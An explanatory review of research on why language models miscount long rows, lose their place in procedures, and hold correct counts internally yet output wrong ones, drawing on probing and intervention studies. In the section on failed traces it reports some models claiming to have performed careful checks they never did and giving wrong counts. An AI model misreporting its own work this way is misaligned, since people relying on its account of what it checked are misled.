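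Models lose count suddenly. Dai and Fan scanned ten models five more times around the limit, and the accuracy of Claude Fable 5 fell from 80% at 313 items to 20% at 345. The drop from 80% to 20% typically spanned about a tenth of a model's capacity, and the widest, in GPT-5.6 Sol, spanned 43%. If each item carried the same small, independent chance e of a slip, accuracy at length n would be (1 − e)ⁿ, and the drop would span twice the capacity. Independent slips therefore do not explain why models lose count where they do.

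The limit is fairly stable. For Claude Fable 5, it was between 328 and 341 in the five extra scans, close to the original 317. For some models, however, a single scan can differ from the others by 20% to 30%, so a gap of that size between two models may not reflect a real difference.

### What the wrong answers look like

At every length, many wrong answers are off by only one to five items. Beyond about a hundred items, some models also miss by about 100 or answer 50 too low. Other answers are round numbers regardless of the true count. Similarly, the blog post *How AI Counts Things* reports that xAI's Grok, with reasoning off, answered "twenty-five" for every picture that contained between 24 and 31 dots.

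When Gemini 3.7 Flash gives a count that is exactly 100 too low, it has evidently lost the hundred before writing the answer, while keeping the rest of the count. Dai and Fan tested whether the error came from writing out a number of several digits by asking for the answer in different forms. With ordinary digits, 32 of the model's 47 errors past the limit were exactly 100 too low. The error persisted when the model had to use English words (31 of 62), so that 297 items became "one hundred ninety-seven", and when it had to put spaces between the digits (42 of 58). When they asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, at lengths up to 479. The model writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it could have lost the hundred there.

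These errors recur reliably enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned eight products that a reseller advertised under different Claude names. All eight had capacities of 460 to 480, were off by one at the same lengths and gave the same answers at nearly every length. The reseller later confirmed that a single model was behind all the names.

### Symbols and separators

Dai and Fan tested 16 models with eleven combinations of symbol and separator, and some changes altered counting capacity several-fold. A model that counted items in the abstract would do equally well with any symbol. The table gives the counting capacity for five of the models.

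| Model | a, with commas | α, with commas | a, with spaces | a, with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 11 | 17 |

Section signs cut the capacity of Claude Sonnet 5 from 89 items to 19 but made no difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The number of tokens per item accounts for only about 1% of the variation within each model, so it does not explain this effect.

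Capacity therefore depends on both the model and the format. Across the 16 models, though, the model explained about 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the format about 6%. The rest came from noise and from formats that affected some models more than others. The model's share was so large partly because the 16 models differed widely. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, the model explained 39% and the format 30%.

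### Why reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking from token use that the setting had taken effect. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. One might expect reasoning models to count further, because written steps let a transformer carry a result forward.

Individual models did change. For half of them the change was between −3 and +7 items, but the capacity of seven rose by more than half and that of two fell by more than a third. DeepSeek's models gained the most. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 36 items to 121 when Dai and Fan gave it four times as many tokens. Gemma 4 26B lost the most, falling from 83 items to about 40 because its traces ran out of tokens on anything longer.

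Sixteen of the 77 models had run out of tokens in this way before their wrong answers established a limit. With the larger token allowance, the median gain across all 77 rose only from zero to one item. The limits of ten of the sixteen remained uncertain, so their true capacity with reasoning may be higher.

Models also sometimes write out steps with reasoning turned off. In the test of answer formats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to give only a number but wrote out its count in most replies, so comparing its results with reasoning on and off means little. But only about 3% of all replies in the main test contained such counting or explanation, too few to account for the median.

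Dai and Fan's explanation is that a row of identical items has no anchors for the totals a model writes down. If this is right, models should get much further on tasks of similar length whose steps they can tell apart. Dai and Fan tested three such tasks:

- Following a shuffled chain of links, each saying that one word points to another.
- Applying a list of additions and subtractions to a starting number.
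- Working through a stream of words with a table that gives the next of four states for each word.

Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at 89 items, but it followed chains of 299 links and kept a running total through 320 updates, the most that the test included. GPT-5.6 Terra has a counting capacity of 115 items and reached 320 steps on all three tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash does not show the same contrast. It can count 352 items but broke down at 276 running-total updates, and the other two tasks ended at 320 steps, below its counting capacity. The contrast therefore depends on two models.

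Dai and Fan found a similar result in a larger comparison, which tested 13 models on counting items and on tracking four objects through a series of swaps. Turning reasoning on increased the number of swaps the models could handle by a median factor of 4.6, but increased the number of items they could count by a median factor of 1.07.

Even a task with good anchors can interfere with counting. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to count and follow a chain of links together, its average counting capacity fell from 95 items to 63, although it got the chain right every time. Most of the other task combinations that Dai and Fan repeated had no clear effect.

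### What the failed traces contain

A model could try to make its own anchors by copying out the row with a number beside each item. This works only if the copy is as long as the original, and Dai and Fan's failed traces show that it often isn't. They collected 1,728 traces from the test, taking up to sixteen from each model setting at a range of lengths. All 697 traces with a wrong or missing answer went into four groups:

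| What went wrong | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has no connection to any counting in the trace | 104 | 15% |
| The model counts a copy that it generated | 247 | 35% |
| A real count of the input contains a slip | 151 | 22% |
| The model does not deliver an answer | 195 | 28% |

These shares are approximate because a language model helped sort the traces under a fixed set of rules and some companies release only a summary of the reasoning. The shares also describe only the sample and don't measure how often each failure occurs in use.

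Some traces give an answer that has no connection to the counting. In 57 of these, the model names a number before it counts anything, and every later check agrees with that number. In the other 47, it describes careful checking but does none. One model, shown 37 items, wrote "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" and gave the count as 36. Its trace contains no visible counting, though 37 items was well within its capacity of 119. 434 of the 697 traces fail a broader test of whether a reader could derive the answer from the trace. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes the reverse in letter counting, where models number the letters of a word correctly and then give a wrong total.

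**Counting a copy.** The model writes out the row, or a numbered list, and reports the length of what it wrote as the count. In 26 traces the copy differs slightly from the original. In 96 it continues past the true end, and in one of these the model reached 1,000 before writing, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." In the remaining 125 the list stops at a round number, which explains some of the round answers described earlier.

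In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models either to write a given number of letters or words, from 10 to 100, or to count an existing row of them. When the instructions told the models to number the items as they went, writing a row was considerably easier than counting one. To write 70 items, a model can number them and stop at 70, but to count an existing row, it also has to detect the end of the original. Without instructions to number the items, none of the five models counted systematically.

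**Slips in real counts.** Most of these traces (95) divide the row into equal groups and get the size of the last, incomplete group wrong. An invented example with 47 items shows how:

> 1. Counting in tens: 10, 20, 30, 40.
> 2. The last group is a, a, a, a, a, which is 5 more.
> 3. 40 + 5 = 45.

Step 1 is correct, because the row contains four full groups. The first error is in step 2, where the last group should have 7 items. The addition in step 3 is right but uses the wrong number from step 2. Each full group has ten items by definition, so the last group is the only one whose size the model has to count. If the true count is 10q + r and the model takes the remainder to be r′, its answer is off by r′ − r, which is never more than nine. This kind of mistake therefore produces many of the small errors.

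In the other 56 traces, the model applies a correct formula to a number it never measured. For example, the number of items in a row is the number of commas plus one, but a model that guesses 44 commas when there are 46 will answer 45 instead of 47.

Grouping causes similar trouble in pictures. In one example from *How AI Counts Things*, Grok divided 26 dots into regions of 4, 5, 6, 5 and 3 and correctly added them to get 23. It had missed three dots, probably at the borders between regions. When the dots were coloured in distinct groups, Grok counted them by colour and answered 26 in five different layouts. This fits the anchor explanation, because the colours gave the model groups it could find again.

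**The model gives no answer.** In 140 traces the model recounts until it runs out of tokens, sometimes after finding and abandoning the right number. In another 55 it settles on a number but leaves it out of the reply. An earlier version of the study, Dai and Fan's *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, includes a trace by DeepSeek-R1 that shows how the repetition starts. Given 96 items, the model copies out the row, suggests counting the commas, decides to count the letters directly, considers grouping them and then copies out the row again. In this case it reached the right answer, after 1,915 tokens.

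Failed counts tend to have longer traces in this task. Past the limit, the median trace was about 2,100 tokens long when the answer was right, 2,700 when it was a wrong number, and 6,400 when the model gave no number. Longer rows are harder to count and take more tokens, so the extra tokens did not necessarily cause the failures.

### Counting items that differ

Most counting outside the laboratory involves items that a model can tell apart, such as the mentions of a name in a report. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count how often each of several words occurred in a Wikipedia paragraph. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of five attempts.

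| Words to count | Minimum length of paragraph | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 words | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 150 words | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 150 words | 95% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 150 words | 95% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 0% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are out of date. Even then, o1 handled the paragraphs in the table almost perfectly, but it scored below 40% when it had to count three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are also reasoning models, so reasoning alone did not guarantee good results. Malek and colleagues suggest that models overlook some words in long paragraphs, and that small errors add up as there is more to count.

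Newer models handle longer texts but still get worse as the text grows. The *Oolong* benchmark (2025) requires a model to combine information from all over a long text, which is a broader task than counting. On its synthetic questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 out of 100 with texts of 8,000 tokens and 62 with texts of 128,000. GPT-5's score fell from 86 to 46 over the same range.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning with immediate answers in twelve sets of small and medium-sized open-weight models. The models had to count up to 20 short records, each giving a score for a city, scattered through an unrelated text. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of immediate answers was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and zero for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

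Shan and colleagues examined attention in two of the models to see why. When a model answers immediately, its attention spreads over all the records. When it reasons, it lists the records one by one, and before it writes each entry, its attention goes mainly to the next record in the text. The city names mark the model's place in the text, so the list shows which record comes next.

Distinct items help much less when the model does not write the list. Dai and Fan gave open-weight models rows that mixed the item to be counted with others, and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% at counts the same models handled well when all the items in a row were identical. Hou and colleagues found identical items slightly harder, but their models had to count everything in the row rather than pick out one kind of item.

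Even after a model writes out the list, its count is right only if it found every record. If it misses each of N records with an independent probability γ, the chance of an exact count is about (1 − γ)ᴺ. Shan and colleagues propose this as a rough explanation of why long texts remain difficult, because γ grows with the length of the text. With five records and reasoning on, Ministral 3 8B was right 97% of the time in texts of 1,000 tokens and 70% of the time in texts of 20,000. By this formula, its chance of missing any one record rose from under 1% to about 7%. At that rate, it would count 20 records correctly 24% of the time.

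## Why a model can hold the right count and state the wrong one

A wrong count has three main explanations. Tokens may hide the items, as they do with the letters of a word. Attention may blend many similar items together, so that the model cannot distinguish 60 from 61. Or the model may form the right count but lose it before producing the output. Researchers can test the first two partly by changing the input. To test the third, they have to examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute during a forward pass.

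### Letters and tokens

The best-known example of a miscount is getting the number of r's in "strawberry" wrong. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". The input doesn't show how each token is spelled, so the model must have learned during training that "raw" contains one r and "berry" two.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, gave eight models 10,000 words and asked how often each letter occurs. GPT-4o, the most accurate, made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most of the others on more than half. The models rarely listed a letter that the word did not contain, and they made few mistakes on letters that occur once. They made many more on repeated letters, usually undercounting them.

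When a letter occurred twice, the error rate was about the same whether both copies were in one token or in two. Errors also correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). Tokenisation therefore explains why a model must have learned a word's spelling, but not why it miscounts letters it can identify. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without reasoning, so their error rates do not describe current models.

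In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of tokens per item affects counting. They gave seven open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked them to reply with only the number of items. Some lists contained common English words and others random strings of consonants and digits. The strings took about four times as many tokens per item, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. This suggests that extra tokens are not the main problem, although the strings are also easier to tell apart than words, which may have helped.

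Tokenisation can still affect counting when it hides the boundaries between items. An unbroken string such as "11111" may reach the model as fewer than five tokens.

### Attention over many similar items

Attention takes a weighted average, because its weights add up to one. The average of ten identical vectors is the same as the average of eleven. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer therefore could not count at all without positional information if every token could attend to every other.

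Real models do have information about order, so some signal of the length remains, but it weakens as the row grows. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one attention step gives equal weight to a start marker with vector s and to n items that all have the vector v. Its output is

(s + nv) / (n + 1) = v + (s − v) / (n + 1).

Adding one item to a row of n items changes this output by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) of the distance between s and v. The change is 1/132 of that distance when the row grows from 10 items to 11, but only 1/2,652 when it grows from 50 to 51. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding erases the difference once the row is long enough.

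Barbero and colleagues prove a similar result for whole transformers. If two rows of tokens are identical except that one has an extra copy of the last token, the vectors from which the model chooses its next token become arbitrarily close as the rows get longer, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for two such rows of ones was close to the limit of numerical precision at about 50 items. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

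This account fits the difficulty models have in counting long inputs. When Shan and colleagues made two models count scattered records without reasoning, the average activations for neighbouring counts moved closer together as the number of records grew. But blurring should make accuracy decline steadily with length, and accuracy on short lists often doesn't follow that pattern. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every 10-item list of common words but only 5% of the 11-item lists, where it tended to answer 12. Its accuracy was 77 percentage points higher at lengths of 10, 12 and 14 than at 11, 13 and 15.

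In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) also measured how widely attention spread over ten repeated words in five small models. Attention spread about as widely in the three models that miscounted as in the two that answered correctly.

### How to read and edit activations

A linear probe is a formula that estimates a quantity from a model's activations. To build one for counting, researchers collect the activation vector h for many lists whose length they know, usually at the last token before the answer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

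estimated count = w · h + b

is as close as possible to the true count. Finally, they apply the formula to lists that they did not use for fitting and round the result to a whole number.

If the probe works on new lists, the count can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, an activation vector could have two entries, where the first equals the count and only the second affects the answer. A probe would then read the count from the first entry even if the model always answered "8".

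Researchers can test whether a model uses the count that a probe finds by changing some activations and seeing whether the answer changes. They may shift the activation vector along the probe's direction, set one component's output to zero, or insert activations from a different prompt. If shifting the vector along the probe's direction raises or lowers the answer as expected, the model uses that direction. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may use the count at another position or in another form. Inserting a whole vector from another prompt is more likely to have an effect, but that vector also carries information other than the count.

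### A readable count behind a wrong answer

Ait Hou and colleagues fitted probes to the activations from 520 lists of common words. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still gave the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes fitted to shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing among 13 list lengths. By this measure, most errors were readout failures, in which the model gives a wrong answer although the right value can be recovered from its activations.

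| Model | Accuracy on common words | Accuracy on random strings | Typical wrong answers on common words | Probe accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Too high, often 13, 14 or 15 | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | A nearby even number | 93% |
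| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | Too low, often 11, 8 or 9 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low | 96% |

A probe might do well just because wrong answers tend to be close to the truth. To check this, Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a second probe to predict the number the model gave. When the model's answer was wrong, the second probe predicted that answer correctly only 40% to 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to recover than the model's own answer. The difference was smallest for OLMo and Llama.

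Probes can read the count only over a limited range. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe for Qwen 2.5 32B only to lists of 3 to 10 items, it gave about 10 for all lists of 11 to 15 and was never right. Longer lists make longer prompts, so a probe could be reading the length of the text instead of the number of items. Dai and Fan separated the two in six other models by mixing other items in with those to be counted. Their probes could read the count and the total length independently, along nearly perpendicular directions.

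The table also shows that models make different errors on identical lists. These patterns can differ within a model family. For example, Gemma 2 9B gives one middling number for longer lists, whereas its larger relative favours even numbers. Qwen already favours even numbers before it is trained to follow instructions, and that training strengthens the preference. In the 32B model, the gap between even and odd lengths on lists of common words grew from 47 to 77 percentage points. Ait Hou and colleagues searched OLMo's public training data but found no explanation for its most common wrong answers.

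### Between the count and the output

At the end of a forward pass, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. The score of token k is

score(k) = W(k) · h,

where h is the final activation vector and W(k) is that token's row in an output matrix. If the direction that encodes the count is at right angles to the row for "3", a change in the count along that direction has no effect on the score of "3".

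Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found this arrangement in Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M. The cosine between the count direction and the rows for numbers never exceeded 0.032 in absolute value, about what a random direction would give. A cosine of 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115.

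Garcia then tried two repairs on Qwen3-8B, with counts from 1 to 9. Retraining only the nine rows for the digits raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose among digits, but accuracy was zero when it could write any token. The second repair retrained a small set of weights in the attention layers and raised accuracy in free writing from 7% to 83%. The digit rows therefore cannot be the only problem, because attention also has to bring the count to the answer in a usable form.

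Later layers can translate the count into another direction before the output, so the right angle alone doesn't explain the errors. They evidently do this sometimes, since Qwen3-8B gave the right number a higher score than any other number from 1 to 20 on 39% of a sample of 500 prompts. Its accuracy before any repair also ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and reply length.

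Other researchers have looked for the layer where the wrong number appears. Their main tool is the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an earlier layer's activations to show which token the model would rank highest if it stopped there. When Venkatesh asked Llama 3.2 1B to count ten copies of "apple", it answered 8, although a probe could read the count almost perfectly in every layer. The lens showed 12 as the top token until the feed-forward network in layer 14 of 16 changed it to 8.

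Venkatesh describes this as a late layer overwriting the correct count, but for ten items the lens showed 12 before that layer, as it did for every length from 8 to 15. Switching the network off did not restore the right answer. The model still answered 8 for ten items, and its answer for twelve items changed from 8 to 16. Results were somewhat better in the larger Llama 3.2 3B, which normally answered 14 for ten items. Replacing the output of a late feed-forward network with its average on lists of different words changed that answer to 11 and produced correct answers for 8, 9 and 11 items. These experiments used one prompt per condition.

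*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in letter counting. Twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters had to say, without reasoning, whether a letter occurred once, twice or three times in a word. Most did little better than chance, and many of the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1. Yet probes recovered the letter count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers at the word's last token. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, so some of the information was lost before the answer.

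Datta and colleagues also used the logit lens, and found that the last two layers shifted probability towards the wrong answer. They measured this only on prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the final layer, and the result is informative only because the shift came so late. The lens may also work poorly on numbers. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried it on counting in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* and rejected it as unreliable.

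Interventions give stronger evidence, and suggest that the same error can have different causes. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late feed-forward network by −0.5. This corrected 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's errors on odd lengths and 25% of Qwen 2.5 14B's, but only about 6% of Gemma 2 27B's, although Gemma also favours even numbers. Even in Qwen 2.5 32B, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong, because it made the model favour odd numbers more without improving its counting.

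### When a readable count has no effect

Dai and Fan studied six open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on rows of identical items both below and above each model's counting capacity. For rows within that capacity, a probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the exact count 69% to 96% of the time in early layers. Its accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower at the last layer.

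Past the limit, no layer gave the exact count. In the earliest layer Dai and Fan tested, the probe's estimate still rose with the length of the row, but in five of the models it rose only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as before, and in the sixth it hardly rose at all. In the last layer of all six models, the estimate fell as the row got longer. This may be partly due to the method, because Dai and Fan fitted the probes to shorter rows and applied them to longer ones, where Ait Hou and colleagues' probe also stopped working.

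When Dai and Fan changed the readable count at the last token, the answer almost never changed, even at lengths the model could count. When they inserted the complete final-layer activations from another prompt, the model began its answer with the first token of the other prompt's answer, even if they restored the readable count to its original value. The answer therefore depended on some other part of the activations.

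The models use the count at tokens before the last one. Shifting the count at every item in the row, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. Past the limit, the effect fell to 0.1 or less. Dai and Fan also replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a row of a different length, then continued the row. The final answer matched the other row's count plus the number of new items in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. In these models, the items near the end of the row carry the count forward, and the value a probe reads at the last token seems to be a by-product.

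Shan and colleagues found a similar result with records scattered through a text. Their probes could estimate fairly well how many records had appeared so far, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction at the last record did not reliably raise or lower the answer. They tried this on only ten prompts per model. By contrast, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that when InternVL2-1B, a small model, counted objects in pictures, a moderate push along the probe's direction improved the counts, though too strong a push made them worse.

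Whether a model holds the right count therefore depends on the length. On lists of up to 15 items, the exact number can often be recovered when the answer is wrong, and using it better could in principle correct the error. On rows past a model's limit, there is so far evidence only of a rough signal of size, not of an exact count.

### Counting by parts

One way around the limit is to divide a long row into groups short enough for the model to count reliably. Hasani and colleagues put vertical bars between groups of identical words, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple", and told the model to write down the number in each group before adding them up. The groups had 6 to 9 items for the three smaller models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows accuracy on the longest rows each model received.

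| Model | Items | Plain row, total only | Plain row, steps written | Divided row, total only | Divided row, subtotals written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For most of the models, neither the bars nor the written steps helped much alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It is a reasoning model, so it may have worked out subtotals in its chain of thought even when prompted only for the total.

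Hasani and colleagues traced the process in Qwen2.5 7B. The internal count restarts at each bar, so it never has to exceed the size of one group. The activations at the last item and last comma of a group hold its count. When the model writes "part 2: 4", attention in the later layers retrieves the number from those activations. When it writes the total, it attends mainly to the subtotals and hardly at all to the original items.

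Two interventions support this description. In the first, setting the activations of a group's last item and comma to zero made the model much less likely to write the correct subtotal. In the second, Hasani and colleagues swapped activations between two solutions at the place where each gives a subtotal. For example, if one solution has groups of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and the other has groups of 5, 6 and 3 (total 14), swapping the second subtotals changes the totals to 21 and 12. The models' answers shifted in this way.

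Writing out the items has a similar effect. Shan and colleagues let two models list the records they found. Erasing the activations of the original records afterwards did not change the accuracy of the final count, but erasing those of the written list instead reduced it from 97% to 1% in Qwen3-8B and from 70% to 15% in Gemma 4 E4B. In Ait Hou and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B counted 97% to 100% of the lists correctly when they wrote out the items first, and the gap between even and odd lengths almost disappeared.

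Hasani and colleagues suggest that dividing a row into groups removes any fixed limit on the length of the row, but each extra group adds another chance of error. If the model gets each subtotal right with probability p and adds correctly, its chance of a correct total for k groups is pᵏ. At the group size given to Qwen2.5 7B, a row of 45 items has about six groups, so the model's 24% accuracy corresponds to about 79% per group. GPT-4o received larger groups, about five per row, so its 86% accuracy corresponds to about 97% per group.

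The method also depends on someone other than the model dividing the row. The prompt already contained bars between the groups, and the researchers chose group sizes that each model could handle. Without the bars, a model would have to find the end of each group itself.

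## Losing the place in a list, a program or a graph

A model counting a row of identical items has to carry only one number forward. Most procedures require more. To add up a column of figures, follow a program or find a route, the model must know where it is, get the right item from that place and record the result before moving on.

### Position, item and state

Suppose a model adds the numbers in the array 4, 7, 2, 9, 5 one at a time. Let p be the current position, a[p] the item at that position and s the running total. Each step performs three operations:

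p ← p + 1, then x ← a[p], then s ← s + x.

The correct totals are 4, 11, 13, 22 and 27. The table shows what happens if one operation fails at the third step and every later step is correct. Positions start at 1.

| What goes wrong at the third step | Position | Item | Total | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 13 | 27 |
| The model moves to the wrong position | 4 | 9 | 20 | 25 |
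| The model fetches a neighbouring item | 3 | 9 | 20 | 34 |
| The model writes the wrong total | 3 | 2 | 14 | 28 |

A wrong position and a wrong item both give a total of 20 at this step. A model that has moved to position 4 continues from there and never adds the 2, while a model that has only fetched the wrong item moves to position 4 next and adds the 9 again. If the trace contains only totals, a reader cannot tell the two mistakes apart until the next line.

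### Fetching the wrong item

Fetching depends on binding, the link between an item and whatever identifies it, such as its position in a list or the name beside it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* that small models often fail at this point. They tested four open-weight models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks that repeat one simple operation many times. Worked examples in the prompt showed the models a fixed layout for their steps, so each type of error had a known place in the trace.

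In one task, a coin starts heads up, and 50 named people take turns flipping it or leaving it alone. The trace should have a numbered line for each person with the name, the action and the new state of the coin. A model can make eight kinds of error, including recalling the wrong name, recalling the wrong action, updating the coin wrongly and stopping too early. Qwen2.5-7B rarely updated the coin wrongly, but it often lost track of whose turn it was, and 78.6% of its errors were wrong names. If it writes "Ava" where "Ethan" belongs, it will probably give Ava's action too, and the coin may end up on the wrong side. Its accuracy was 46%, about the same as guessing.

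The table shows the same model's main errors on the longest version of each task for which the paper gives an error breakdown. Main errors are types that each make up at least 30% of the total.

| Task | Main errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | Wrong name | 78.6% |
| Adding and subtracting 50 numbers | Wrong operation recalled (plus or minus) | 76.3% |
| Counting objects in a list of 30 | Wrong name | 96.2% |
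| Multiplying a three-digit by a six-digit number | Wrong digit, or result shifted by the wrong number of places | 96.3% |
| Following 30 moves between folders | Wrong move recalled, or depth miscalculated | 56.4% |
| Checking which of 20 students are working at a given time | Wrong time recalled, or condition misjudged | 100% |
| Joining the last letters of 10 words | Letters joined wrongly | 52.1% |

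A model can lose its place in long multiplication even when every product it computes is correct. To multiply 326 by 3589, it multiplies 326 by 9, 8, 5 and 3 in turn and shifts each result one place further to the left. It may skip the 8 and go straight to the 5, or it may shift 326 × 5 = 1,630 by one place instead of two and write 16,300 instead of 163,000.

Fetching is not always the weakest operation. When joining letters, Qwen2.5-7B mostly found the right letters and made its mistakes when adding them to the string. The weakest operation also differs between models on the same task. In the coin problem, Llama 3 8B's most common error (72.4%) was copying the coin's final state wrongly into the answer after tracking it to the end.

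Dai and Fan attribute the difficulty of counting identical items to a lack of anchors. In the coin problem, each line has a number and a distinct name. These anchors make it possible to find the right line, but a small model may still pick the wrong one. Larger and newer models do much better at such tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, followed 299 shuffled links in Dai and Fan's test.

### Competing attention heads

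Li and colleagues then examined what happens inside Qwen2.5-7B when it is about to write a wrong name. Each attention layer contains several heads, which choose the positions they take information from independently of each other. This model has 784 heads in total. To measure the effect of one head, the researchers set its output to zero and calculated

effect on a token = probability with the head − probability without it.

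They first looked for the heads that put the answer into the residual stream. Most of these were in layers 20 to 26, and six of the ten most important were the same whether the model wrote a right name or a wrong one. When they read two of these heads with the logit lens, the wrong name ranked between second and third on average and the right name between fourth and fifth, out of the whole vocabulary, so the heads were carrying the right name even when the model wrote another.

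The difference appeared in earlier heads, which influence the answer indirectly. Some of these were necessary for any sensible output. Among the rest, the heads that supported right names hardly overlapped with those that supported wrong names. Switching off any one of four heads that supported wrong names raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. Li and colleagues conclude that the model has a working process for finding the right name, but that competing heads sometimes suppress it.

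Part of this result is expected because probabilities add up to one. If only two names are serious candidates, anything that makes the wrong one less likely makes the right one more likely. The first measurements also used just ten right and ten wrong predictions. A follow-up on 100 new wrong predictions and 300 right ones is more convincing, because switching off a head corrected many of the errors and left most right predictions intact. It is still unclear what these heads normally do. Li and colleagues suggest that they respond to local patterns, such as repetition, but did not test this.

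They also built a repair that works while the model is writing. It measures the model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of token t. This is zero if the model is certain. When H exceeds 0.3, a separate model with half a billion parameters selects three heads from a short list. The system switches each of them off in turn and keeps the token that wins a majority vote. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven tasks. Some of the tasks were longer for some models, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

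| Model | No repair | Automatic repair | Repair with errors located perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

The automatic repair raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. In the last column, the system was given the location of each upcoming error, but not the right token, and accuracy rose by almost 20 points. Uncertainty is evidently a weak signal of where to intervene. Qwen2.5-7B's average entropy at wrong tokens was between 0.07 and 0.24, depending on the task, so many errors must have fallen below the threshold of 0.3. Even with perfect detection, the model failed on 39% of the problems.

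Switching off a head might help only because it pushes the model off its first-choice token. To test this, Li and colleagues banned that token and let the model sample another. This helped slightly with coin flips but made multiplication and the folder task considerably worse, so it does matter which head is switched off.

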